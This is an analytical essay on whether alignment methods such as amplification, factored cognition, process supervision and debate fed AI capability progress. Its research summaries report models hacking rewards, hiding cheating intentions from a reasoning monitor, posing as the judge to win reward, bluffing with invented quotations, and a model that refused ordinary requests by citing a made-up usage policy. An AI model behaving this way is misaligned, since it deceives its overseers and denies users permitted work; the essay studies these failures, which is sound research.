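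The loop also depends on a great deal of human work, because people have to choose the tasks, write the checkers and notice when a model is exploiting them. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) lists the collection of checkable reasoning tasks, together with RLVR, among the shifts in AI that human researchers reached only after significant effort and many dead ends.

Most reasoning models also don't complete the distillation step, since training improves their written working but doesn't remove the need for it. Forethought proposes a loop closer to AlphaGo Zero, in which a model reasons at length and a new model learns to reach the same final answer without the hidden steps, then reasons at length about harder problems. Ord thinks this could plateau quickly, need ever larger models or take too long per round, but he regards AlphaGo Zero as proof that a small team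 can make such a loop work. He also worries that a company could run many rounds in private. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for training computation, but on his reading it requires oversight only when a company deploys the model.

### Deep Cogito

The clearest use of the name IDA in capability work comes from Deep Cogito, a San Francisco start-up. According to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*, it launched publicly in April 2025, having already raised $13 million in seed funding. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) is subtitled "Introducing IDA as a path to general superintelligence". The company released five models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. It said that a small team had developed them in about 75 days and that each outperformed the best open models of its size on most standard benchmarks.

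In July, Deep Cogito released four models with 70 billion to 671 billion parameters. According to its *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), the company had spent less than $3.5 million on training all its models to date, including data and experiments. It said that the largest model matched a recent version of DeepSeek-R1 while using 60% shorter chains of reasoning. The low cost is less surprising given that Deep Cogito started from models that Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had already paid to train.

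The company calls IDA an "alignment strategy", but its amplification step differs from Christiano's. The company's version consists of "subroutines that usually involve more computation", which a footnote likens to step-by-step reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses. No human overseer splits the questions or decides how to combine the results. People influenced the model through some human-made training data, but they did not provide the oversight that was supposed to make amplification safe. The company presents it as an advantage that the model's ability no longer depends on how clever its overseers are.

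In Christiano's version, the overseer supplies the goal and limits what the loop can reach. *Capability amplification* asks whether people who know no calculus, and who each work for only one day, could together write a good textbook on general relativity. None of them could learn the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across the group. If no arrangement of such people can write the book, no number of rounds will produce a model that can. Deep Cogito aims for "unbounded" improvement by replacing the overseer with extra computation, but this doesn't by itself remove limits, since AlphaGo Zero also had no overseer and still reached a plateau.

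Deep Cogito's benchmark results are weak evidence about the loop, because it mainly compared its models with other companies' differently trained models rather than with the same models trained without IDA. The shorter reasoning is more relevant, because a model that had absorbed the results of long reasoning should need less of it. But Deep Cogito also trained its largest model's reasoning process directly to discourage what it calls "meandering", which could shorten the reasoning without making the model more capable.

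By November the company's main explanation no longer used the name. Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) attributes the model's short reasoning to "process supervision", feedback on the reasoning steps as well as the final answer. The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek* reproduces a company chart in which the new model used an average of 4,894 tokens (short pieces of text) per benchmark question, compared with 9,178 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

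### The loop in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, treats IDA as a capability breakthrough. In its fictional March 2027, a company called OpenBrain uses IDA to help build Agent-3, a cheap, superhuman programmer. Amplification here means letting a model think for longer, running many copies, or both, then keeping only the best answers. Distillation trains a new model to get the same results faster. Like Deep Cogito, the scenario cites AlphaGo as the precedent. Its definition of IDA doesn't mention a human overseer.

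The scenario links to the 2018 amplification paper when it mentions earlier "minor successes" in self-improvement for general intelligence. The paper tested amplification on five puzzles with exact rules, which is thin support for that description. The scenario's explanation of what has held the loop back is more persuasive. Early versions have worked for years on mathematics and code, according to the scenario, because methods for amplifying a model often need a true measure of accuracy. In the story, returns become huge when models get good enough at judging more subjective work. That is a forecast, but it correctly identifies this kind of judgment as the missing part. Anyone can let a model think for longer, but picking the best of a hundred reviews of a dam report requires a judge who can assess their quality.

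### Whether capability researchers got the loop from safety research

Judged by dates alone, safety research has a good claim to the idea, though dates don't settle the matter. In December 2014 Christiano described what he called bootstrapping, in which an overseer judges an AI assistant with the assistant's help, so that the overseer improves as the assistant does. He defined capability amplification in October 2016, seven months before Anthony and colleagues published expert iteration and a year before AlphaGo Zero.

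But expert iteration also builds on older methods. Anthony and colleagues present it as an extension of imitation learning to problems for which no good expert exists. Without the step that improves the expert, one version of their algorithm reduces to DAgger, an established imitation learning method. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classes both expert iteration and AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, as forms of approximate policy iteration, a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms that repeatedly improve a way of acting and then learn the improved version. The Forethought essay credits DeepMind, Anthony's team and Christiano with finding the loop independently.

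The documented borrowing is mostly by amplification research from capabilities research. Christiano wrote about AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, calling it a "nice proof-of-concept" for his approach, and the 2018 paper cites both AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration. A year earlier, he had thought capability amplification was probably not a good research direction for machine learning researchers interested in alignment, and was better suited to people with a philosophical focus. He later wrote that training methods would probably have taken this form even if nobody had read his work.

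Deep Cogito is a harder case because it took the name of its method from safety research and may also have been encouraged by that research. But its July announcement explains the whole method through AlphaGo, so the company could have arrived at it without reading alignment research. Showing that Christiano's work sped up the development of these models would require evidence that the engineers learned something from it that they hadn't already learned from the work on games.

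Because the two loops share a form, a better way to distil long reasoning into a model would help both, and safety researchers who worked on distillation would also be doing capability research. Work on the amplification step is easier to separate from capability research. In his post on AlphaGo Zero, Christiano argued that using its kind of tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned, but that letting an already aligned system think for longer might. A company that cares only about performance has no reason to prefer the second method unless it works better.

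Safety research added the overseer, which Deep Cogito left out and reasoning models replace with a checking program. Safety researchers are therefore unlikely to have caused the gains so far. They would be much more likely to cause future gains if they found a reliable way to judge answers that no program can check, because the loop could then run on tasks where it currently has no trustworthy answers to imitate.

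## Task decomposition, from factored cognition to AI agents

Iterated amplification depends on splitting hard questions into easier ones, and this splitting is useful without any training. A developer can get better work from an existing model by writing a program that divides a task among many calls to it. Ought wrote such programs to make AI reasoning easier to supervise. Many AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks, now divide work in a similar way.

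### How a decomposition program works

Ought's best-documented program determines whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was, which medical reviewers often need to know. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (*Iterated Decomposition*, 2023) wrote it for a version of GPT-3 that could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, including both prompt and answer, so a full research paper often did not fit.

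In one of their examples, researchers gave communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania either the antibiotic azithromycin or a placebo. The program pursues two lines of inquiry. It looks for a placebo among the trial's arms, the groups that receive different treatments, and it separately asks about every paragraph of the paper. Each call to the model receives only a small part of the problem:

| Step | What the model receives | Answer in the example |
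|---|---|---|
| Rank paragraphs | Two paragraphs, and the question of which better describes the trial arms | Paragraph 12 beats paragraph 7 |
| Name the arms | The top-ranked paragraphs | Azithromycin, placebo |
| Look for a placebo arm | The arms' names and short descriptions | Yes |
| Check whether participants could tell which arm they were in | The same, with a follow-up question | Yes |
| Check each paragraph | One paragraph, and the question of whether it shows that the trial used a placebo | Yes, unclear, and so on |

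Fixed rules, not the model, then combine the answers:

- If participants could tell which arm they were in, the arms give the answer "unclear".
- If any paragraph indicates that there was no placebo, the paragraphs give the answer no. Otherwise they give yes if any paragraph indicates a placebo, and no if none does.
- The final answer is yes if one line of inquiry gives a yes and the other does not contradict it.

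Here the check of the trial arms returns "unclear", the check of the paragraphs returns "yes", and the final answer is "yes". That answer is correct, but the check of the arms was wrong, because the placebo came in a bottle identical to the antibiotic's and participants had no obvious way to tell them apart. A developer can find this mistake because Ought's software records every call, whereas nobody would have noticed it if a single model had read the paper and answered "yes".

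On trials set aside for testing, the program classified 98% of 48 cases correctly. Ought's product at the time used a simpler method, which answered from only the most relevant paragraph and classified 71% correctly. Accuracy at describing the placebo rose from 25% to 65%, though on only 20 cases.

Almost all of the gain in classification came from asking about each paragraph. The inquiry into trial arms, which copied how the researchers reasoned, contributed very little because it repeatedly produced the mistake in the example. Whenever it found a placebo arm, it also classified the placebo as one that participants might be able to identify. A keyword search for terms like "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% without a language model. But it described only 10% of the placebos correctly, so the model calls mattered more for that harder question.

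Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that their programs helped mainly by letting the model make better use of a long text. Such gains may shrink as developers build models that can read more at once. The researchers also refined each program by running it on examples with known answers, finding the step that failed, rewriting it and trying again. The regulator with the dam report has no such answers. The experiment therefore shows that splitting a task can make a model more accurate, but it does not show that people can design a good split for work they cannot check.

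Splitting a question into parts can also help a model combine facts it already knows. Press and colleagues (2022, summarised by Reppert and colleagues) found that a model still got about 40% of questions wrong among those for which it could answer every subquestion correctly. It did better when it wrote out its reasoning, and better again when it asked and answered its own follow-up questions.

### Ought's tools and its claim about capabilities

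In October 2022, Ought released ICE, its software for writing and inspecting these programs, hoping others would help advance process-based supervision (Ought, 2022). The accompanying tutorial, *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), shows how to split questions recursively. One example is the question of how creatine, a dietary supplement, affects cognition. Without subquestions, the model's answer is that creatine improves cognition in people with Alzheimer's disease and other forms of dementia. With one layer of subquestions, the answer is that the evidence is mixed, and with two layers, it is that the evidence is inconclusive. The more cautious answers are probably better, but the tutorial does not measure their accuracy.

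Ought used the same approach in Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds academic papers and extracts information from them. By early 2022, about 1,500 people used it each month, and it became a separate company in 2023.

Ought openly wanted to improve a particular kind of capability. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) describes a spectrum of machine learning systems that runs from process-based to outcome-based. People build process-based systems from steps they understand, and they supervise each step. Outcome-based systems are trained end to end, which means that training adjusts the whole system at once to improve its final results.

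The essay argues that process-based systems should be safer in the long term because they give AI no outcome measure to exploit. It also argues that in the short term they have "better differential capabilities", meaning they help most with tasks whose outcomes are unavailable, such as long-range forecasting, AI policy and alignment research. End-to-end training does best on tasks with quick feedback. Ought's examples include keeping people watching videos, persuading them in short conversations and developing toxic molecules. If developers are going to improve AI at those tasks anyway, better forecasting and planning could help society cope.

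A reader on the EA Forum asked whether Elicit might speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Ought conceded a "non-zero contribution to ML capabilities" but expected Elicit to reduce risk overall. Ought argued that if Elicit were useful enough to speed up capabilities research substantially, it would also be very useful to safety researchers. Ought planned to concentrate on safety-related work but admitted it wasn't yet doing this very well.

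That argument is incomplete. If Elicit makes both safety and capabilities researchers 10% faster, safety research keeps its place relative to capabilities research, but legislators and everyone else who doesn't use Elicit have less time to prepare. Good reasoning is also hard to confine to good uses. A program that finds the weak assumptions in a vaccine forecast can also find them in a plan for training a larger model. Ought's claim is more plausible when the choice is between two ways of building AI than when it is between building a better research assistant and not building one.

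### From recipes to agent scaffolds

Like Ought's programs, agent scaffolds divide a task into subtasks, give each subtask its own context (the text a model can read when it answers), and combine the results. They add tools, memory that lasts between calls, and the ability to act in the world by editing files, running software or sending messages.

Ought's work already overlapped with some of these additions. The *Primer* has chapters on searching the web, running code and letting a model choose its next action. In one example, the model's unaided answer to 578,921 times 12,312 is off by about 96 million, but it gets the right answer when it can write a Python expression for the computer to evaluate. Stuhlmüller and colleagues warn that running arbitrary code from a model is dangerous and suitable only for highly experimental programs, though coding agents now do it routinely.

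Anthropic described one commercial system, the research feature of its Claude models, in June 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 plans the research and starts several subagents that search in parallel. The subagents run on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Another agent handles citations, and a memory module helps combine the results.

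Anthropic, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, compares search to compression. Each subagent reads widely in its own context and passes only the most important material to the lead agent. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, the multi-agent system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to identify the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. This task is easy to split because a subagent can look up one company without knowing about the others.

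The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the task. According to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance, and the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A fairer test would give the single agent the same number of tokens, although its context might fill up before it used them all. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* notes that multi-agent systems are less effective when the parts of a task depend closely on one another, as in coding.

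A second approach lets the model decide how to divide a long text. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) stores the text as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it all in the model's context. The model writes code to inspect the text, then calls itself or another model on selected parts. The method can process inputs up to a hundred times longer than the model's context window.

Decomposition also helps with texts that fit in a model's context window. Models often become less accurate as their context grows, a problem that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls "context rot". The guide reports that a recursive system using the smaller GPT-5-mini beat the full GPT-5 on difficult long-context tests, at a lower cost per query. This is better evidence for decomposition than Anthropic's result, because neither a stronger model nor higher spending can explain the improvement.

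*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a precise definition of a closely related process. The system keeps a stack of contexts, and the model reads only the top one. At each step, the model's output does one of two things:

1. A call pauses the current context and places a new one on top, which contains only the subproblem.
2. A return removes the top context and adds its answer, but none of its working, to the context below. When only the original context is left, its return is the final answer.

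Suppose a problem has ten subproblems, each of which takes 2,000 tokens to solve and has a 20-token answer. A model that works through them in one context accumulates 20,000 tokens of reasoning. If it instead solves each one in a recursive call, the parent context gains only 200 tokens of answers, plus the text of the calls.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats this as one of many ways to choose what a model reads. Let x be everything the model has written so far, and let Π(x) be the part it can see. Applying Π again changes nothing, so Π(Π(x)) = Π(x). Other choices of Π include showing only the most recent text or retrieving relevant passages.

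Factored cognition also restricts what each worker can read, but Ought did this to keep every step small enough for a person to check, whereas the recursive systems do it to solve longer problems. A parent context that receives only an answer cannot detect a mistake in the steps that produced it. People can still check those steps, but only if the developer keeps a record of them.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, went further by training a model to divide work. Its Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, could direct up to 100 subagents making up to 1,500 tool calls, and Moonshot reported that this finished tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Moonshot trained the coordinating model with reinforcement learning and left the subagents unchanged. It first rewarded the coordinator for running subagents in parallel, then shifted the reward towards success at the whole task. Training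 shaped how the model divides the work, whereas Ought's developers wrote the question tree for the placebo program by hand.

### Where developers got the idea

Safety researchers described this kind of system early. Christiano has said that a post he wrote in 2015 presents language model agents in essentially their current form. But there is little evidence that developers based their agents on that work.

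Some of the best evidence that task decomposition had independent origins comes from Ought. Reppert and colleagues at Ought list 35 earlier works on splitting up and supervising reasoning, only one of them Ought's own. Much of the list is mainstream research on answering questions, using tools or writing long stories. They also note that multi-step programs had long been a staple of language processing. In May 2022, Google researchers published least-to-most prompting, in which a model lists simpler subproblems and solves them in order. They borrowed the name from educational psychology.

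Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Christiano recalled that people also came up with this idea independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020. OpenAI staff had discussed it even before they trained GPT-3. Christiano's own team worked there, so safety research could have influenced those discussions, but the other discoveries suggest that the idea was easy to find.

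The newer systems fit the same pattern. *Recursive Language Models* cites Anthropic's documentation on subagents, a 2023 method for reading long texts interactively, and several tests of long-context reasoning. Its conclusion presents recursion as a way to improve performance and doesn't mention oversight. In 2022, Omar Khattab, one of its authors, had published a system for combining search with model calls, which Reppert and colleagues include in their list. Anthropic likewise explained that its research system uses subagents because they allow a broader search.

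The two groups had some contact. Reppert and colleagues thank Harrison Chase and Stanislas Polu for comments on Ought's paper. Chase and Polu created LangChain and Dust, two early tools for building applications from chains of model calls, but both tools already existed by then. ICE had a small following. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, recorded in May 2025 that 549 users had starred, or bookmarked, the project on the code-hosting site GitHub.

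*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a 2021 paper by OpenAI researchers including Christiano, is more likely to have influenced later developers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise the summaries, until it had covered a whole book. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a program with the same structure for summarising a large collection of code. However, anyone whose text is too long for a model is likely to think of splitting it up, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that later developers learned the method from OpenAI's safety researchers.

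### Rewarding each reasoning step

Once a model works in visible steps, a developer can reward the steps as well as the final answer. Ought argued for this kind of training in its 2022 essay, but warned that it might lose to end-to-end training. If a developer starts with a sensible division of a task and then adjusts every component to improve the final result, the components gradually lose their original meanings. Ought expected strong pressure to make such adjustments, and thought outcome-based systems would be much harder to abandon than to adopt.

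Later that year, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first direct comparison between rewarding final answers and rewarding reasoning steps, using school mathematics problems. Rewarding final answers produced about as many correct answers with less work for human labellers, but rewarding steps produced reasoning with fewer mistakes. Ought's essay credited Uesato and Christiano for its ideas, so Ought and DeepMind were in contact.

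In 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reported a larger effect in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or neutral. OpenAI trained one model to predict these labels and another to predict only whether a solution's final answer was right. For each test problem, a third model wrote up to 1,860 solutions, and each of the first two picked the one it rated highest.

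The step-by-step scorer rated a solution by multiplying the probabilities it assigned to each step being correct. If a solution has ten steps and the scorer gives each a 98% chance, the solution scores 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If it gives one of those steps a 30% chance instead, the score falls to about 25%, even if the final answer looks plausible.

This scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the scorer trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two scorers had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller, more controlled comparison, and step-by-step feedback again did better. They concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because they considered it safer and it also performed better. They hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it, but cautioned that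 they did not know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

If that conclusion is right, it also describes a capability externality. Safety researchers were directly involved in this gain. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, was a co-author, and Reppert and colleagues had thanked him and Uesato for comments on their paper. But the experiment only used step-by-step feedback to choose among solutions, and did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them.

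Later reasoning models mostly still wrote out their steps, but their training did not depend on rewarding each one. When DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1, it listed step-by-step reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It found steps hard to define in general reasoning and hard to check for correctness, and it said that using a learned model to judge them led to reward hacking. Since rewarding the final output had been enough for DeepSeek-R1, process supervision again looked like extra work in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Some developers, such as Deep Cogito, still use process supervision.

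Rewarding steps can also make a model harder to supervise. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks while another model checked its reasoning for signs of cheating. At first the model often openly wrote that it planned to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to cheat without revealing its intention. OpenAI advised developers against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

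Ought's programs have some protection against this. Reppert and colleagues point out that when a model writes its reasoning and answer together, the answer may not depend on the reasoning. If a separate call has to answer using only the written reasoning, the answer must depend on it. Hiding the original problem from the second call provides this protection, which most reasoning models lack because they work in a single context.

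### Whether better agents make AI safer

Even if agent scaffolds owe little to safety research, safety researchers have to decide whether to help improve them. Christiano discussed this in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which defends publishing what evaluators learn about AI agents. He thought that agents built from readable steps were an unusually safe route to powerful AI, for three reasons:

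- Such an agent takes steps that people would rate highly given its goal. Nobody has to specify a measurable outcome, so there is less for the agent to exploit.
- A better scaffold reaches a given level of ability with a weaker model inside it. Christiano thought that a model was less likely to be secretly working against its developers if people had designed more of the system and training had shaped less of it.
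- People can more easily understand what the system is doing, and have more places to intervene.

Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. He also argued that if they spent only millions on scaffolds, cheap improvements would accumulate, and someone could later make them all at once. Finding some of them early would leave fewer for later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he thought anything from zero to 0.9 days was plausible.

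Let r be the share of a day that comes back, and v the value of a day later relative to a day now. The trade is worthwhile if rv is greater than 1. Nobody has measured r or v, but Christiano guessed that for technical safety research, a day with very powerful AI systems was worth about twice as much as a day in 2023. With r = 0.5 and v = 2, the gain and loss are equal. If r is only 0.2, society would need to value the later day more than five times as much as the earlier one for the trade to be worthwhile.

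Christiano tentatively guessed that better agent designs were good on balance, but he strongly discouraged anyone from working on them as a way to improve safety, because capabilities researchers would make the improvements anyway.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments about where the technology was heading. He knew of almost no task on which splitting the work into separate calls beat a good prompt, and noted that AutoGPT, a popular agent of the time, did not really work. He expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated environments, which would produce agents that plan internally and are hard to audit or align. Another commenter pointed to Voyager, a Minecraft agent that performed worse when its developers removed parts of its scaffold. Habryka accepted the example, but suspected that a company like OpenAI would get the same result with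 reinforcement learning and a much simpler scaffold.

Christiano replied that he saw a 50% chance that splitting tasks into separate contexts would improve performance about as much as chain-of-thought reasoning had. He expected end-to-end training to make at most a marginal difference to agents' performance, and he expected agents trained this way to keep using reasoning steps, subtasks and tools that people could at least superficially understand.

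Agents in 2026 partly support both views. Splitting work across separate contexts clearly helps with broad research and very long texts, so Habryka's doubts about decomposition have not held up for those tasks. But it helps with fewer kinds of tasks than chain-of-thought reasoning, which helps with coding as well as research. Christiano was right that trained agents would still write readable text, divide up tasks and use ordinary software tools.

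But Christiano badly underestimated end-to-end training. Reinforcement learning on final results produced the reasoning models and much of the progress in coding agents, as Habryka had predicted. He had also written that agents might reach human-level usefulness before anyone saw serious reward hacking. Coding models trained against tests have since learned to exploit those tests, and Gui found that leading models still look for leaked solutions to hard problems.

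People had debated whether to build agents through human-designed decomposition or end-to-end training, but developers combined the two. *Recursive Language Models* reports small experiments in which training a model to work recursively improved its results, and proposes more of this training as another way to scale up AI. Kimi's coordinator had already been trained with reinforcement learning to divide tasks. This resembles the drift that Ought warned about, in which people begin with a sensible division of labour and then let training change it.

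The change weakens Christiano's safety argument more than his forecasts suggest. His first two reasons depended on agents choosing steps that people approved of and on people designing much of the system. His third reason holds up better, because an auditor can still read the instructions that Kimi's coordinator gives its subagents. But the coordinator learned to write those instructions because they led to good results, and training never required them to describe its goals in full.

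## Debate as a training signal where answers cannot be checked

RLVR doesn't extend to most valuable work, such as writing a research plan or a legal strategy. Even in coding, as Kenton and colleagues point out in a post about their research, developers want code that people can maintain as well as code that passes tests. An AI developer with no interest in safety therefore has a commercial reason to want a reward for work that no program can check, and debate might provide that reward.

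### The demand for a better reward

In The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher reveals details of new AI model with potential performance leap*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that the more verifiable a task is, the more easily current methods can automate it. For less verifiable tasks, developers have to hope that skills carry over from checkable ones, or fall back on weaker methods such as imitation.

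Skills carry over better from open-ended tasks to checkable ones than the reverse. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares small models trained on different kinds of prompts, with rewards from either a checking program or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict preferences. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and coding almost as much as RLVR on mathematics did. But performance on open-ended tasks improved substantially only with a reward model, and improved more when the training prompts were more open-ended. If the same is true of larger models, a better reward for open-ended work would also make models better at checkable work.

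Developers currently reward open-ended work with ratings from people or from other models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes problems with both. People's ratings are expensive, and developers usually collect them in advance, so the model being trained may have changed by the time they use the ratings. Ratings from models, used in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), are cheaper but easier to exploit. Kenton and colleagues think RLAIF could become the main way to train models on tasks without known answers, with each generation of models judging the next.

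Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show that this can go badly wrong. They trained small judges to imitate a larger model's ratings, then used the judges to train other models to follow general instructions. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, the trained models got higher and higher scores from them but lower scores from the larger model. When the judges reasoned first, the larger model also rated the trained models highly, but one of those models, a small Llama model, had learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note saying the refusal was appropriate. On a creative writing benchmark with a different judge, this model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

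Developers can try to screen out easily fooled judges before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies which known tricks a model learns to use against a given judge, to help with this screening. Debate instead helps the judge during training. A critic that earns reward when the judge rejects an answer has a reason to point out, for example, that a usage policy cited in the answer doesn't exist.

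### One training step

In the main version of debate that Kenton and colleagues tested, one model plays both Alice, who proposes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. A training step works as follows:

1. Alice reads a mathematics problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
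3. The judge, a separate model that training never changes, reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and r is the share of verdicts in Alice's favour.
4. Alice receives a reward of r and Bob receives 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.
5. The training algorithm updates the shared model to make high-scoring solutions and critiques more likely.

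The algorithm samples several solutions to the same problem to see which score well, and several critiques of a single solution to see which of those score well. About half of each batch trains the model as Alice and the rest as Bob.

Suppose Alice writes two solutions to a problem, one correct but clumsy and the other wrong but polished. The judge's votes might be:

| Solution | Votes for Alice without a critique | Votes for Alice after a critique |
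|---|---|---|
| Correct but clumsy | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Wrong but polished | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Bob's critiques cause training to make the correct solution more likely instead of the polished mistake, even though nobody has told the algorithm which answer is right. This depends on his critiques lowering the reward for wrong solutions more than for correct ones. If Bob could talk the judge down to two votes in both cases, both solutions would get the same reward.

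### Results from debate training on mathematics

Kenton and colleagues trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those in the AIME competition. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run with RLVR.

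| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and RLVR:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 0.45

The ranking is more certain than this percentage. The researchers pooled three runs with the judge alone and four with debate, and estimated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak. They admit this is overconfident, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They ran RLVR only once, so another run could shift the 45% noticeably.

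They also tracked how reliable the judge remained, using the Matthews correlation coefficient. It equals 1 if the judge's verdicts always match the truth and is around 0 if they are no better than chance. Let TP and FP be the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects. The coefficient is then

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

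For example, suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.58. Later the model still solves 70 problems but writes more persuasively, and the judge accepts 68 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. The reward rises because the judge now accepts 95 solutions instead of 73, but the coefficient drops to 0.15.

Training with the judge alone followed this pattern. Reward kept rising while the judge's reliability fell steadily, and accuracy declined after its peak. The model learned to insert text posing as the judge or as Bob. About 90% of its solutions contained such text 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

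With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Alice still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but did not develop the same tricks. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped and to quibble over ambiguous wording. One version of Bob's instructions included confirming correct solutions, but by the end of training Bob rarely did so, because agreeing with Alice earned little reward.

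This could matter more in practice than the difference between the peaks suggests. The researchers could find the peaks because they had the correct answers. A developer training a model to review dam reports would see only the reward, which keeps rising after the judge stops being reliable, so the developer could easily train for too long.

Tricks for fooling the judge also generalised more easily than mathematical skill. With an AI judge, reward on new problems stayed closer to reward on training problems than it did with RLVR. Kenton and colleagues suggest that one trick can fool a judge on almost any question, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. They warn that even a few exploitable prompts could therefore greatly affect the model's behaviour.

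### Weaker judges, word limits and cost

Scalable oversight has to work when the judge is much less capable than the model. To test this, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. This judge was least reliable alone, more reliable with a critique, and most reliable with a critique followed by a rebuttal from Alice. With both, it was nearly as accurate as the normal judge with a critique alone. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge. However, Bob often bluffed the weakened judge, for instance by making up quotations from Alice's solution.

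In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for exceeding the limit, which restored the balance. They think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge by default, unless developers restrict the players with measures like these. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the model's accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge.

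A 150-word limit is a bigger handicap when debating a 300-page report than a competition problem. Bob may need more than 150 words to explain why an assumption in chapter 9 undermines a calculation in chapter 14. The researchers acknowledge that the limits can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

Debate training is also slower. To keep the two players stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a quarter. Only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, still below RLVR's, and the researchers don't know why.

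One possible reason is that Bob struggles to get true information across to the judge, a weaker model. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train Bob. When they rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, Bob learned to do this reasonably well, but progress was slow when they rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

Two simpler remedies performed worse than the judge alone. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions sped up reward hacking, and making Alice write numbered steps lowered accuracy. In preliminary tests, debates against a critic that didn't learn were no better than the judge alone, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice.

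### When a critique improves the judge's verdicts

Elasky and colleagues studied the reward without training a model on it. They asked strong models to solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles, then had weaker models judge whether the answers were correct. In their version of debate, a critic reads the answer and may agree or disagree with it. They compared this with consultancy, in which the model that wrote the answer argues for it and no critic replies.

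The judges' scores are macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything gets a low score even if most answers are correct. The table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in percentage points. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking, based on a review of cases where its verdict was right.

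| Model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
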